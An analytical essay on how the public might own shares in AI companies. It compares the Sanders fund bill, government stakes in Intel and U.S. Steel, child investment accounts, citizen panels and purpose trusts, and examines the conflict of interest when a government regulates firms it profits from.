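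The goals can also conflict. Suppose one of the companies develops a model that drives trucks. The model would earn $5 billion a year and prevent 1,000 road deaths a year, but it would put 200,000 drivers out of work. The commission has to decide whether its directors should support the release.

Public safety is a reason to release the model. Worker welfare seems to be a reason not to, although some of the lives saved would be drivers' own. The effect on competition depends on whether other companies have similar models, and the effect on the environment depends on whether smoother driving saves more fuel than the extra trips encouraged by cheaper freight would use. Solvency is a reason to release the model only if the company is short of money, because a company can stay solvent without making much profit. Profit isn't one of the five goals, even though the public's annual payments would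 depend on it.

If the directors delayed the release for a year, 200,000 drivers would keep their jobs for that year and 1,000 people would die, which is one death for every 200 jobs kept. Many voters would find this an easy choice, but the drivers might disagree if they had no other way to support their families. The bill doesn't help the commissioners choose. The labour representative could oppose the release and the public-safety representative could support it, and both would be following the law.

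Congress could rank the goals. If it put public safety first, the commission would have to support the truck model, and voters could check whether it did. But the drivers would then lose every such conflict, even when the gain in safety was small.

A better answer might be to release the model and share some of the money. A fifth of the first year's $5 billion would give each driver $5,000 for retraining or living costs. The fund's directors would hold half the seats, so they would need at least one private director's support to order this. That support might not be hard to get, because private directors may not want to offend the government. American Action Forum worries that fear of retaliation would make private directors change their positions even when this harmed the company or its customers. This is speculation, but the worry is reasonable when a shareholder can also award contracts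 and write regulations.

The public might never learn how its directors had voted on the trucks. At least every three months, the commission would have to publish how it had voted the fund's shares, in machine-readable form, but the board would decide on the release, and boards meet in private. The bill also requires an annual report on what happens in boardrooms. However, this covers "each commissioner serving on the board of directors", and another clause bars commissioners from those boards, so read literally, the report would be blank. Sanders surely meant the fund's representatives, and Congress could correct this by changing a word. Even then, the report would leave out important information that the company hadn't made public, which would usually include its plans for unreleased models.

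### Intel, U.S. Steel and shares without votes

The US government's stake in Intel comes with much less power. The government agreed to pay about $8.9 billion for 433.3 million shares, and it already owed Intel most of that money in grants. Intel described the 9.9 percent stake as passive, with no board seat or special right to information.

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, describes how the Commerce Department must vote its Intel shares. The department must vote for the board's candidates and any proposal the board recommends, and against everything else. However, it can vote freely on proposals that would break its agreement with Intel, make the agreement harder for Intel to keep, or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government.

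A promise to vote with the board favors the people already in charge. If every Intel shareholder voted and the government voted its 9.9 percent with the board, a rival candidate would need about 55.5 percent of everyone else's votes to win a majority (50/90.1). Intel warned that the arrangement would reduce other shareholders' influence. On the same terms, a fund with half the stock would make the board almost impossible to defeat, leaving other shareholders with almost no way to hold it accountable.

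The agreement also gives the government influence over Intel that doesn't depend on votes. The government can buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each if, within five years, Intel stops owning at least 51 percent of its foundry, the business that makes chips for other companies. Because Intel's share price has risen, the government would be buying well below the market price, at the other shareholders' expense. This gives shareholders who might otherwise want to sell the foundry a good reason not to.

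U.S. Steel's golden share does the opposite, giving the government vetoes but no dividends. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), the government can block decisions such as moving the company's headquarters, sending production or jobs abroad, cutting promised investment, buying certain competitors and closing some American plants. The government can also appoint one independent director, S&P Global reported. Britain, Brazil and China have long used similar arrangements, according to Fortune (2025).

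Very few steps separate voters from the company here. While Trump is President, the company's charter requires the written consent of "Donald J. Trump" or somebody he designates. Under any other President, the power passes to the Treasury and Commerce Departments, as the news outlet Spotlight PA (2025) found in the company's filings. The White House said, contrary to the charter, that the share belonged to whoever was President. In November 2025 Trump wrote that he held the share and named a Commerce Department official, William Kimmitt, to exercise its powers.

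Congress could write the vetoes into law instead of leaving a President to negotiate them. The *Build America Fund Act* (Deluzio, 2026) proposes a public fund for manufacturing that could buy shares in a company only if it also got a veto over a set list of decisions, including closing strategic factories, selling the company to foreigners and mass layoffs. Thirteen governors would run the fund for staggered six-year terms, so their seats wouldn't all open at once. However, the section on governors doesn't protect them from dismissal, so a President might be able to fire all 13 before their terms end.

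With a list of vetoes, companies and voters know in advance what the government can stop, but the list can't cover everything. A veto over mass layoffs probably wouldn't help the truck drivers, because they would work for the AI company's customers. A veto over dangerous models wouldn't help them either, since the truck model saves lives.

Non-voting shares, which Baker prefers, would earn money for the public without changing who controls the companies. The fund could still sue directors who broke their duties to shareholders. Because the fund would have no votes to cast, it would need no commission for people to argue over, and a President would gain much less by putting loyal people in charge of it. But non-voting shares would not address the concern that a few founders and directors have too much power.

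| Design | Public share of profits | What the public's side can do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders fund | 50 percent | Block shareholder motions, pass them with some private support, place directors on boards | Seven commissioners |
| Intel stake | 9.9 percent at the start | Vote with the board, with three exceptions | The Commerce Department |
| U.S. Steel golden share | None | Veto listed decisions, appoint one director | Trump while he is President, then the Treasury and Commerce Departments |
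| Non-voting shares | Whatever the law sets | Sue directors who break their duties | The fund's managers |

### Independent of whom?

Protecting commissioners from politicians also protects them from voters. Suppose all seven take office in January 2028 and the public soon dislikes how they vote. If nobody can dismiss them for their decisions, they stay until January 2033, through two presidential elections and a midterm. If the President can dismiss them, whoever takes office in January 2029 can do so on the first day. A President could use that power to carry out the voters' wishes, or to try to make AI companies favour his own party.

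The U.S. Supreme Court prefers the shorter chain because voters who dislike an agency's work then know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". It also argues that insulating officials from the President tends to increase Congress's authority over them, quoting what Elena Kagan wrote as a law professor in 2001. Kagan is now a justice and was one of the three dissenters in *Slaughter*.

The argument applies well to the Sanders bill, whose commissioners would owe their places largely to the Senate majority leader and the Speaker. Most Americans never get to vote for or against either, because a single state elects the majority leader and a single congressional district elects the Speaker. Calling the commission independent would hide the two leaders' influence from people who wanted to know whom to blame.

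But Congress may have been willing to create powerful agencies only because they were independent. Gorsuch and the dissenters both raised this possibility, as the Congressional Research Service notes. A Congress willing to give an independent commission half the votes in the AI industry might well refuse to give them to the President. After *Slaughter*, Congress may not be able to give a commission those votes without risking that the President will control them.

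Congress can still limit how much power the commissioners could misuse. The commission would be well worth taking over if it had half the votes in every large AI company and five goals that could justify almost any decision. If the law let it veto only a short, public list of actions, a President would gain less by controlling it, and voters could more easily tell whether it was doing its job. But voters would also have less say over company actions that weren't on the list.

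## Could citizens control the shares without the government?

If party leaders or a President could take over a public commission, one alternative is to give the shares to citizens themselves. Something close to this is already under way for American children. In 2025, Congress created Trump Accounts, which are tax-favoured investment accounts for people under 18. On 25 November 2026, SpaceX, which owns xAI, promised one new share to every active account, and Elon Musk promised to add one of his own shares to each.

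### Two shares for every child

*Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'* (Lin, 2026) reports that nearly 70 million accounts existed by October and values the two shares at about $255 per child, or nearly $18 billion in total. The accounts held just over $9 billion at the start of December, according to *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (White House, 2026). If every account qualified for the shares, about two-thirds of the accounts' total value would be in SpaceX stock. In July, when a share cost $165, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, promised one each to more than 2 million children, according to *SpaceX No. 2 exec donates $320 million of stock to Trump Accounts* (Hoffman, 2026). By late November the price had fallen to about $127.

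Musk wrote that "every child in America" would receive the shares, but the total gift could be much smaller. News Made Clear's *Will every child in the U.S. get two SpaceX shares?* (2026) points out that SpaceX limited its half to "currently active" accounts without defining the phrase. The government opened more than 60 million of the accounts automatically, and parents have to claim them before managing them. If only claimed accounts counted, and there were 10 million, the gift would be worth about $2.5 billion.

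SpaceX plans to transfer its shares in December 2026, and Musk plans to transfer his in June 2027, when he becomes free to sell or give away his stock. Families generally can't sell donated shares for five years, or until the end of the year in which the child turns 17 if that comes sooner. A ten-year-old who gets a share this December could sell it in December 2031, while a child who turned 16 this year could sell in January 2028. The ten-year-old's money would then have to go into an index fund and stay in the account until adulthood.

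It is not yet clear who will vote the shares. Under the May 2026 version of Robinhood's *Trump Account Trust Agreement*, the child owned the account, a parent or another adult acted for the child, and the brokerage firm Robinhood held legal title as trustee. That version accepted only cash, and Robinhood has since replaced it. If parents do get the votes, the unclaimed accounts will have no verified adult to cast them. American brokers generally can't vote customers' shares in director elections without instructions, so if Robinhood follows this practice, most of the children's shares may go unvoted.

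Even if every family voted, they would have little influence over SpaceX. Before the gift, the company had 8.25 billion Class A shares with one vote each and 5.33 billion Class B shares with ten votes each. The children would get about 140 million Class A shares, which is 1 percent of the company but 0.23 percent of the votes. Musk has about 82 percent of the votes. He has promised every child another share each year. If he did this for ten years and nobody sold, the recipients would own about 6 percent of SpaceX but have less than 2 percent of the votes.

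Musk's extra votes have no set expiry date, according to Gadget Review's *Zero Recourse*. Small shareholders may also struggle to put questions to a vote. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, lets listed companies require shareholders to own $1 million of stock, or 3 percent of the voting shares, before they can submit a proposal. If SpaceX applied the rule, about 3,900 children would have to combine their shares to reach $1 million.

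The government also influences what these individual accounts can hold. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury and IRS to Accept Philanthropic Stock Contributions for Trump Accounts* (2026), donors transfer stock to the Treasury, which accepts only stock it has approved and passes it on as the donors instruct. Apart from donated stock, the accounts generally have to hold low-cost funds that track an index of mainly American companies, according to the IRS, the federal tax agency. A family that sold its SpaceX shares and bought an index fund would usually leave the shareholder voting to the fund's manager.

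### Why small owners rarely vote

Even if Musk gave up his extra votes, so that control of SpaceX depended on its other shareholders, a family with two shares would have little financial reason to study the candidates for the board.

At the November price, SpaceX is worth about $1.7 trillion. If a better board raised its value by 1 percent, an investor with 5 percent of the shares would gain about $870 million and could afford to hire a team of analysts. The family would gain $2.55. It would also gain this whether or not it had voted, unless its own two votes decided the election. Voting is worth the trouble financially only if

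*p* × *g* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the family's votes decide the result, *g* is what it gains if the better side wins, and *c* is the cost of finding out which side is better. Even if *p* were one in a million, the left-hand side would be far less than a cent. An hour spent reading about the candidates costs more than that.

In 1932, the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means classified 44 percent of the 200 largest American companies as controlled by their managers, because no owner had a large enough stake to challenge them. Today, individual investors in the United States vote roughly 30 percent of their shares, while institutions vote most of theirs.

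That 30 percent is still much more than the formula predicts. The finance researchers Alon Brav, Matthew Cain and Jonathon Zytnick found that people with more at stake vote more often, but some vote even when they have almost no chance of affecting the result. Those who vote also tend to oppose the managers of companies that are doing badly. Citizens might take even more interest in an AI company that affects their jobs or their children's schools, but they would also disagree more about what it should do.

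### When owners want different things

Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, argues in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996) that this kind of disagreement helps explain who owns companies. Owners have to monitor managers, bear risk and make decisions together. When their interests differ, they spend time arguing and forming alliances, and may still choose badly. For example, if a decision gives 51 owners $1 each and costs the other 49 owners $10 each, it passes by majority vote even though the group loses $439 overall.

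Hansmann observed that worker-owned businesses do best when the workers have similar jobs, as partners in a law firm do. Farmers' cooperatives often handle a single crop. Outside investors may be no better than workers or farmers at supervising managers, but most of them want the same thing, a higher return, so they have less to argue about.

Citizens would be much more like a mixed workforce than like investors, because their interests would differ even if they all held equal stakes. Suppose the family with two SpaceX shares also pays the company $20 a month for a chatbot. A 10 percent price cut would save it $24 a year. Even if the shares lost 9 percent of their value, about $23, the family would be ahead after one year. Another family with the same two shares and no subscription would lose the $23.

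Three groups can even disagree in such a way that no option has stable majority support. Suppose the shares of Lantern, the invented tutoring company, belong equally to savers, parents who pay for the tutor, and people who worry about its effect on children. They have to decide what to do with this year's profit:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savers | Higher dividends | Lower prices | More safety spending |
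| Paying parents | Lower prices | More safety spending | Higher dividends |
| Worried citizens | More safety spending | Higher dividends | Lower prices |

The worried citizens put lower prices last because cheaper lessons would lead more children to use the tutor. The savers and the worried citizens would vote for dividends over lower prices. The savers and the parents would vote for lower prices over safety. The parents and the worried citizens would vote for safety over dividends. Whatever Lantern does, two-thirds of its owners would prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in 1785.

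Somebody has to break the cycle, usually by deciding the order of the votes. If the chair first holds a vote between dividends and lower prices, then one between the winner and safety, safety wins. If the first vote is between lower prices and safety, and the second is between the winner and dividends, dividends win. The option the chair leaves out of the first vote always wins, so a chair who knows what the owners want can choose the result without breaking any rule.

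Voting cycles may be rare. If each voter in a large electorate were equally likely to rank three options in any order, a cycle would occur about 9 percent of the time, and researchers have found few clear cases in real elections. But control of the agenda matters even without a cycle, and in a company with millions of small owners, the board normally sets the agenda.

### What happened to the vouchers

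Czechoslovakia and Russia gave their citizens claims on state companies in the early 1990s. Both governments wanted to create private owners quickly, in countries where few people had savings.

In Czechoslovakia, adults could buy a book of voucher points for about a week's wages and bid the points for shares. About 8.5 million people took part in the first round, in 1992. Most didn't want to study hundreds of companies, so they handed their points to investment funds, which ended up with about 72 percent of all the points. A young businessman, Viktor Kožený, attracted hundreds of thousands of people to his Harvard funds (unconnected to the university) by promising to pay them ten times what their voucher books had cost.

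Banks set up many of the other large funds, and the state still owned large stakes in the banks. A bank could therefore lend to a company while its own fund helped choose the company's directors. Some fund managers moved company assets into their own businesses, a practice Czechs called "tunnelling", and left small investors with nearly worthless shares. A Czech court later convicted Kožený of fraud in his absence.

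Russia gave vouchers to about 144 million people, almost the whole population, and let them sell immediately. Many sold for a few dollars when inflation was very high. The rules also favoured company insiders. At roughly three-quarters of the companies, workers and managers chose an option that let them buy 51 percent of the voting shares cheaply. By 1994, insiders owned about two-thirds of the average privatised company. Workers often held more shares than managers, but they depended on the managers for their jobs and seldom voted against them.

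Control later became much more concentrated. In 2003, according to the economists Sergei Guriev and Andrei Rachinsky, 22 businessmen controlled about two-fifths of sales in the industries they studied. The vouchers were only one cause, as the government had also auctioned large stakes in oil and metals companies to a few bankers on very favourable terms in 1995.

The United States protects investors much better than either country did, so outright theft on this scale is less likely. But the Czech funds had gathered most of the points before anyone stole anything. People gave up control because choosing companies was hard work and the funds offered to do it for them. American families who invest in index funds have made the same choice, although their fund managers are usually far more honest.

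Electricity cooperatives are a useful comparison because each member normally has one vote, however much power they buy, and can't sell it. Members also live near each other and want much the same thing, reliable and cheap electricity. Yet the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, an American group that favours local ownership, found in 2016 that over 70 percent of rural electric cooperatives had turnout below 10 percent in board elections. At 10 percent turnout, just over 5 percent of members can choose the board.

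Some of those who don't vote are probably content. At the Pedernales Electric Cooperative in Texas, members sued in 2007 over the managers' spending and an election system that let the board protect its own seats. They won open elections, and dozens of candidates ran the next year. Small owners can take back control when something goes wrong badly enough, but they have to find out first. Members can see their electricity bills rise, but an AI company's decision to skip a safety test may leave no sign for years.

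### Banning sales

A ban on selling shares would have stopped Russians from trading their vouchers for a few dollars. Congress imposed such a ban when it settled Alaska Natives' land claims in 1971. It transferred land and money to new corporations and gave about 80,000 Alaska Natives shares that they could not sell for 20 years. Before the ban expired, Congress extended it indefinitely but let each corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. Native shareholders and their heirs still own the corporations.

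But Congress gave the original shares only to people alive when the law passed. Those born later had to inherit shares or wait for a corporation to issue more. A fund for all citizens would face the same difficulty every year as children were born and immigrants became citizens. The fund could issue shares that end when their owners die, which would free up shares for new citizens, but then people couldn't leave their shares to their children.

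A ban also stops people from selling when they need money for rent. It would be reasonable to let them sell the right to a few years' dividends while keeping the vote, although investors would pay little for such an uncertain income.

The company's managers would be best placed to take control under this arrangement. Nobody could buy up the shares of a badly run company and replace its board, and most owners would still have little reason to vote. Managers could ask shareholders to sign over their votes, then use those votes to stay in office. The five-year limit on the SpaceX gift is too short to keep ownership spread out, and until it ends, a family that dislikes what the company does cannot sell its shares.

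### Letting fund investors choose

A fund manager could let investors decide how to vote the fund's shares, an arrangement called pass-through voting. The large American managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have all introduced versions of it. Investors can do this in minutes instead of weeks because they usually pick a general policy, such as supporting the board or giving more weight to the environment, and the manager applies it at thousands of companies.

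In 2025, only about 80,000 of roughly 4 million eligible Vanguard investors, or 2 percent, took part in the programme. It was new, and participation had about doubled in a year, so the figure could rise a lot. Even if it rose tenfold, the manager would still have to decide what to do with four-fifths of the votes.

Suppose the 70 million children's accounts held a larger block of voting stock, and parents representing 2 percent of them gave instructions. The manager could:

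- **Leave the other votes unused.** The founders would then have even less opposition.
- **Use its own judgement.** The manager would control 98 percent of the block.
- **Copy the parents who responded**, casting the whole block in the same proportions as their votes. The parents of 1.4 million children would then speak for 70 million.

If all the votes went to whichever side won among those parents, the parents of just over 700,000 children could direct the entire block. A political party or a company with many loyal customers might be able to organise a group that size. Splitting the votes in proportion to the responses would make this harder, because a group with 51 percent of the responses would get only 51 percent of the votes.

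Whoever writes the list of policies also has a great deal of influence. An investor who cares about AI safety can't vote for it if every policy on the list concerns executive pay or carbon emissions. Fund managers have a reason to keep the list mild, because they want AI companies to hire them to run employee pension plans. A public body could write the list instead, but it would need protection from the politicians the accounts were meant to avoid.

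### Panels of randomly chosen citizens

A random panel gives a few people a good reason to become informed. Organisers could draw 100 citizens by lottery, pay them for their time, and let them question the company and its critics over several weekends before deciding how to cast the public's votes. Each member would have a hundredth of the decision instead of a seventy-millionth. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales and the political theorist Hélène Landemore have proposed assemblies like this for investors in large funds.

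A larger random panel is more likely to decide as most citizens would. If 60 percent of citizens would support a decision after hearing the evidence, a random panel of 100 has about a 97 percent chance of approving it by majority vote. A random panel of seven, the size of the commission in the Sanders bill, has only about a 71 percent chance.

Ireland asked a panel of 99 citizens and a chair to consider its constitutional ban on abortion in 2016 and 2017. The members recommended large changes, and 66 percent of voters approved the repeal in a 2018 referendum. The panel seems to have judged the public's views well on a subject that politicians had avoided for decades. But it considered one big question, and an AI company's shareholders may have to decide dozens of smaller ones each year.

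Discussion may also make voting cycles less likely. The political scientists Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean found that more people ranked the options along a shared scale, such as from least to most regulation, after deliberating. A cycle can't happen if everyone's ranking follows the same scale, because each side has to win over the people in the middle. The effect was larger on subjects people hadn't thought about much before, which probably include the governance of AI companies.

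Members are hard to bribe in advance because nobody knows who they will be. It would be easier to influence them through the people who invite witnesses, write the briefing papers and phrase the question. If an AI company is the only source of information about its unreleased model, it can shape the decision without speaking to any member in private. Many people refuse invitations to serve, so those who accept tend to have spare time and an interest in the subject. Organisers can balance the panel by age, sex and region, but it is harder to find people who don't care about AI and persuade them to give up several weekends.

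The panel could reduce these risks by choosing some of its own witnesses and hiring engineers with no ties to the company. It would still need legal access to confidential information, and the company would want panel members to keep it from the public they represent.

### Trusts with a mission

*Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes*, an August 2026 contribution to Jacobin's debate about AI, proposes purpose trusts as owners instead of the government. It doubts that a large government stake would produce the results socialists want while the very rich have so much political power. Under its proposal, several trusts could pursue different ideas of what AI is for.

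In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. A purpose trust serves a mission instead. In 2022, the founder of the outdoor clothing company Patagonia and his family put all its voting stock, 2 percent of the shares, into a purpose trust. The other 98 percent went to a nonprofit that spends the dividends on protecting nature. Since the trust controls the company while the nonprofit gets the money, neither has a reason to sell it for a quick profit.

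Nobody can buy the votes of a foundation's trustees on a stock exchange, and the trustees don't need millions of people to take part in elections. In Denmark, foundations have long controlled large companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Studies there have found that these companies tend to last longer than others and are about as profitable, although founders may have put their stronger companies into foundations.

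Trustees are the people most likely to capture a purpose trust. If they choose their own successors, as Anthropic's do, a small group can stay in charge indefinitely and gradually reinterpret the trust's mission. A founder who picks the first trustees can influence the trust for decades. Because the trust has no beneficiaries who could sue the trustees, the law usually lets the founder name an enforcer who can sue them, but the enforcer may be their friend. Giving this job to a state attorney general would involve an elected politician again, although one who could act only when the trustees had broken the rules.

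Having several trusts makes it harder for one group to control everything, but it doesn't settle disagreements inside a company. If three trusts each held a third of Lantern's votes, and one sought higher dividends for citizens, another lower prices and the third safety, they could end up in the same cycle as the three groups of owners. This would be less of a problem if each trust controlled a different company, because customers could then choose between a cheap tutor and a cautious one. That choice wouldn't protect people from a dangerous model, because one reckless company could harm people who had never used its products.

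A combination of these remedies looks better than any one alone. A trust could hold the voting shares permanently, citizens could receive the dividends in their own accounts, and a new panel drawn by lottery could choose a few of the trustees each year. Citizens wouldn't have to follow every shareholder vote, and the trustees couldn't appoint their friends. A company or party that wanted control would have to influence several panels in a row, which is harder than winning over one Senate majority leader. Someone would still need to oversee the people who run the lottery and brief the panels. The trust would also need enough votes to influence company decisions, and no founder has yet offered the public that many.

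## What happens when the government regulates companies it profits from?

Even if citizens or trusts held the public's shares, the government would decide how strictly to regulate AI companies. If the companies' profits went to the Treasury or to voters' bank accounts, the government would have a reason to regulate them less strictly. Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, make this their main objection to the senator's plan. They expect a government with a stake would be tempted to remove regulations, suppress competition, let companies exploit workers and users, and encourage people to use AI even where it isn't appropriate.

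If Nvidia's value doubled from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, for example, the public's shares in it would double too. The fund's managers would then want, as much as any private investor, for Nvidia to sell more chips at home and abroad. But the US government also restricts exports of advanced chips to China for security reasons.

A government can profit from companies it regulates without owning shares in them. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China in exchange for export licences, according to the Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. On $10 billion of sales, the government would get $1.5 billion, but only if it granted the licences.

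Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, who warns that a government with a stake in an AI company may hesitate to intervene over safety, competition or content. The journalist Brad Stone suspects this is one reason the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have been so willing to offer stock. Sanders and Schneier also think AI billionaires expect favourable policies worth more than the shares they give up.

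If OpenAI's owners gave away 5 percent of the company, government policies that raised its value by only about 5.3 percent (1/0.95 ≈ 1.053) would make their remaining 95 percent worth as much as before. At its March valuation of $852 billion, that increase would be about $45 billion.

Sanders and Schneier also point to Norway, whose public fund owns shares in oil companies but doesn't seem to have made them greener. This is weak evidence about the effect of owning shares, because Norway gets most of its oil money from a 78 percent tax on oil companies' profits and from oil fields it partly owns. Norway would still depend on oil if the fund sold all its oil shares. It has also taxed carbon emissions from its offshore oil industry since 1991.

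### Two weeks in June and July

The debate became less hypothetical in June 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke to Sam Altman on 24 June about OpenAI's unreleased model, GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Two days later, at the administration's request, OpenAI released the model only to customers the government had approved. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) explain in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that officials were worried about hackers because the model was much better than earlier ones at finding and exploiting security flaws. OpenAI called the delay voluntary but didn't want the process to become permanent.

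OpenAI's talks about giving the government 5 percent of its stock became public on 2 July, six days after the limited release. OpenAI announced on 7 July that everyone would get the model, and released it two days later. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talking to the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied that the government had approved the release, saying "no such permission is required or granted". But Lutnick had reportedly warned Altman not to release the model without approval.

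The timing doesn't show that OpenAI offered shares to get its model released, though it looks suspicious. Altman first suggested a government stake in early 2025, more than a year before the delay. Anthropic's experience also counts against a simple trade of shares for permission. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company took them offline worldwide. The models came back online on 1 July, before OpenAI's full release, although Anthropic doesn't seem to have offered the government a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

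Still, the episode shows how easily the conflict could arise. Lutnick's department tested GPT-5.6, restricted Anthropic's models and votes the government's Intel shares. Altman had also reportedly raised the idea of a government stake in OpenAI with Lutnick. If the government had owned that stake in June, officials deciding whether to hold back GPT-5.6 would have had what Axios called a "vested interest" in the outcome.

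Owning shares in AI companies would have been especially awkward for the government because it had no settled rules for approving their models. Roytburg and Nolan describe critics' fears that an informal system, with no published criteria or right of appeal, would let officials favour some companies over others. If a government that owned part of OpenAI had approved its model in two weeks and made a competitor wait two months, outsiders could not have told whether the reason was security or money.

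### Moving $40 billion, or destroying it

Suppose the government delays a company's new model for safety reasons, and the company loses $40 billion in pre-tax profit. A two-week delay would probably cost far less, but a large round number makes the comparison easier. Assume that companies pay 21 percent tax and distribute the rest to shareholders.

If the company's customers switch to an American rival, the rival earns the $40 billion and pays the same $8.4 billion in tax, so the government's tax revenue doesn't change. But if the government owns 5 percent of the delayed company and none of the rival, it loses 5 percent of the $31.6 billion left after tax, or $1.58 billion.

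If the government delays every company's models and nobody earns the $40 billion, it loses the $8.4 billion in tax as well as its share of the dividends.

| What the public owns | Government's loss if the profit moves to a US rival | Government's loss if nobody earns the profit |
|---|---|---|
| No shares | $0 | $8.4 billion |
| 5 percent of the delayed company only | $1.58 billion | $8.4 billion to $9.98 billion |
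| 5 percent of every company | $0 | $9.98 billion |
| 50 percent of every company | $0 | $24.2 billion |

The second row has a range because the loss depends on how much of the $40 billion the partly public company would have earned.

A stake in one company gives the government a reason to favour that company over its rivals. If the government delayed a rival and $40 billion of profit moved to the company it partly owns, the government would gain $1.58 billion. Equal stakes in every company remove this reason, but they make any limit on the whole industry more expensive for the government. If it owned half of every company, it would lose almost three times as much from such a limit as it would if it only collected tax.

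Altman's plan for every leading AI company to contribute the same percentage would avoid favouritism among them if they all joined, but it wouldn't protect a new company that the fund had no stake in. Any profit a newcomer took from the older companies would reduce the fund's income, so the government would have a reason to hinder newcomers. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* warns that a government shareholder could protect established companies in this way.

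If customers switched to a Chinese company that paid no US tax, the government would get none of the profit from those sales. American officials already worry for strategic reasons that safety rules will help China, and a large public stake would give them a financial reason too.

Taxes create some of the same conflict. Raising the corporate tax rate to 24.95 percent would bring in as much as adding a 5 percent stake in every company, and the government would then lose the same $9.98 billion from an industry-wide delay. Sanders and Schneier suggest two other taxes, Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on the energy that data centres use and a tax on tokens. Both would raise more money when people used more AI, even carelessly, so the government would gain from encouraging careless use. But a tax that applies to every company gives the government little reason to favour one over another.

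Share prices also react faster than tax revenue. A safety law might reduce profits gradually over ten years, but investors would lower the share price as soon as they expected the law to pass. Under the Sanders bill, a law that reduced the fund's market value by 10 percent would cut the maximum payment by about $100 per person. Voters might blame the law for the smaller payment because they wouldn't see the accident it prevented.

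### When the money would change a decision

The table shows the government's loss, which differs from the country's. Shareholders as a group lose the full $40 billion, whoever they are. Leaving aside customers who have to wait for the model, an official who cared equally about everyone would compare that $40 billion with the harm the delay prevented. If the delay prevented $50 billion of harm, it would be worthwhile whatever the size of the government's stake.

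Ownership changes the decision only if officials value government revenue at more than it is worth to society. Let *H* be the harm prevented, *L* the profit lost, *R* the part of that profit that would have gone to the government, and *w* the extra weight that officials give to government money. They will approve the delay if

*H* > *L* + *w* × *R*

Suppose officials treat every dollar the government loses as if it were worth $1.50, so *w* is 0.5. They would count the cost of the delay as $44.2 billion if the government owned no shares, about $45 billion if it owned 5 percent of every company, and $52.1 billion if it owned 50 percent. If the delay prevented $50 billion of harm, they would approve it in the first two cases but reject it in the third.

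It is reasonable to give government revenue some extra weight, because the government would have to replace any it lost, and higher taxes elsewhere might discourage people from working or investing. The conflict of interest comes from any weight beyond that. A safety inspector whose salary doesn't depend on the fund might give revenue no extra weight, while a President who has promised voters larger payments might give it a lot.

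Governments sometimes restrict things that make them money. Many tax cigarettes heavily but still ban smoking in public places. Britain plans to end sales of new petrol cars even though fuel duty brings in more than £20 billion a year. In Japan, though, the Finance Ministry owns about a third of Japan Tobacco and also oversees the tobacco business, and most restaurants could allow smoking until 2020. This one case can't show how much the shares contributed, because tobacco farmers and restaurants also opposed stricter rules.

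### How regulators treat publicly owned firms

In the largest comparison, *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) examined whether public and private organisations complied equally with American environmental law. It used government records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and on 4,277 water suppliers from 2010 to 2013. The analysis compared organisations in the same state and year, and controlled for factors including their size, past violations and local poverty.

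Public organisations broke the rules more often:

| Type of violation | Average in the sample | Difference for public organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Any clean-air violation by a power plant or hospital | About 11 percent of them each year | 9 percent more likely |
| Serious clean-air violation | About 5 percent of them each year | 20 percent more likely |
| Unsafe drinking water or inadequate treatment | 0.15 violations per supplier each year | 14 percent more violations |
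| Failure to test water or report results properly | 0.69 violations per supplier each year | 29 percent more violations |

The absolute differences are smaller than the percentages suggest. Public ownership raised the chance of a serious clean-air violation by about one percentage point, and it added roughly one health violation a year for every 50 water suppliers. When Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of large polluter instead of only power plants and hospitals, they no longer found a statistically significant difference in clean-air violations.

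Regulators were also about 20 percent less likely to fine a public power plant or hospital that had broken the rules, but no less likely to punish it in other ways, such as with a warning. They took formal action against public water suppliers slightly less often, but that difference could be due to chance.

Konisky and Teodoro attribute the pattern to politics. A private company can often pay for a new filter by raising its prices, while the manager of a public water system may have to persuade elected officials to approve an increase. Regulators can't realistically close a town's only water system, and fines work less well on a public supplier because the people who drink the dirty water end up paying them.

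Regulators usually had no financial stake in the public power plants and water suppliers they treated more gently, so their leniency is different from a government protecting its own profits. Local governments owned 87 percent of these public plants and 95 percent of the public water suppliers, while federal and state agencies enforced the rules. A 5 percent stake also wouldn't turn OpenAI into a public agency, since it could still raise its prices and would still lose customers to competitors. The findings are a better guide to full nationalisation than to a small government stake.

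In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) also argue that if the two companies collapse financially, the government should turn them into public agencies. National laboratories would develop the models, and local or regional bodies would run the data centres like water or electricity utilities. They expect democratic oversight to replace the pressure for profit. But Konisky and Teodoro found more violations at organisations that mostly had no shareholders, so removing the profit motive might not make AI developers follow safety rules.

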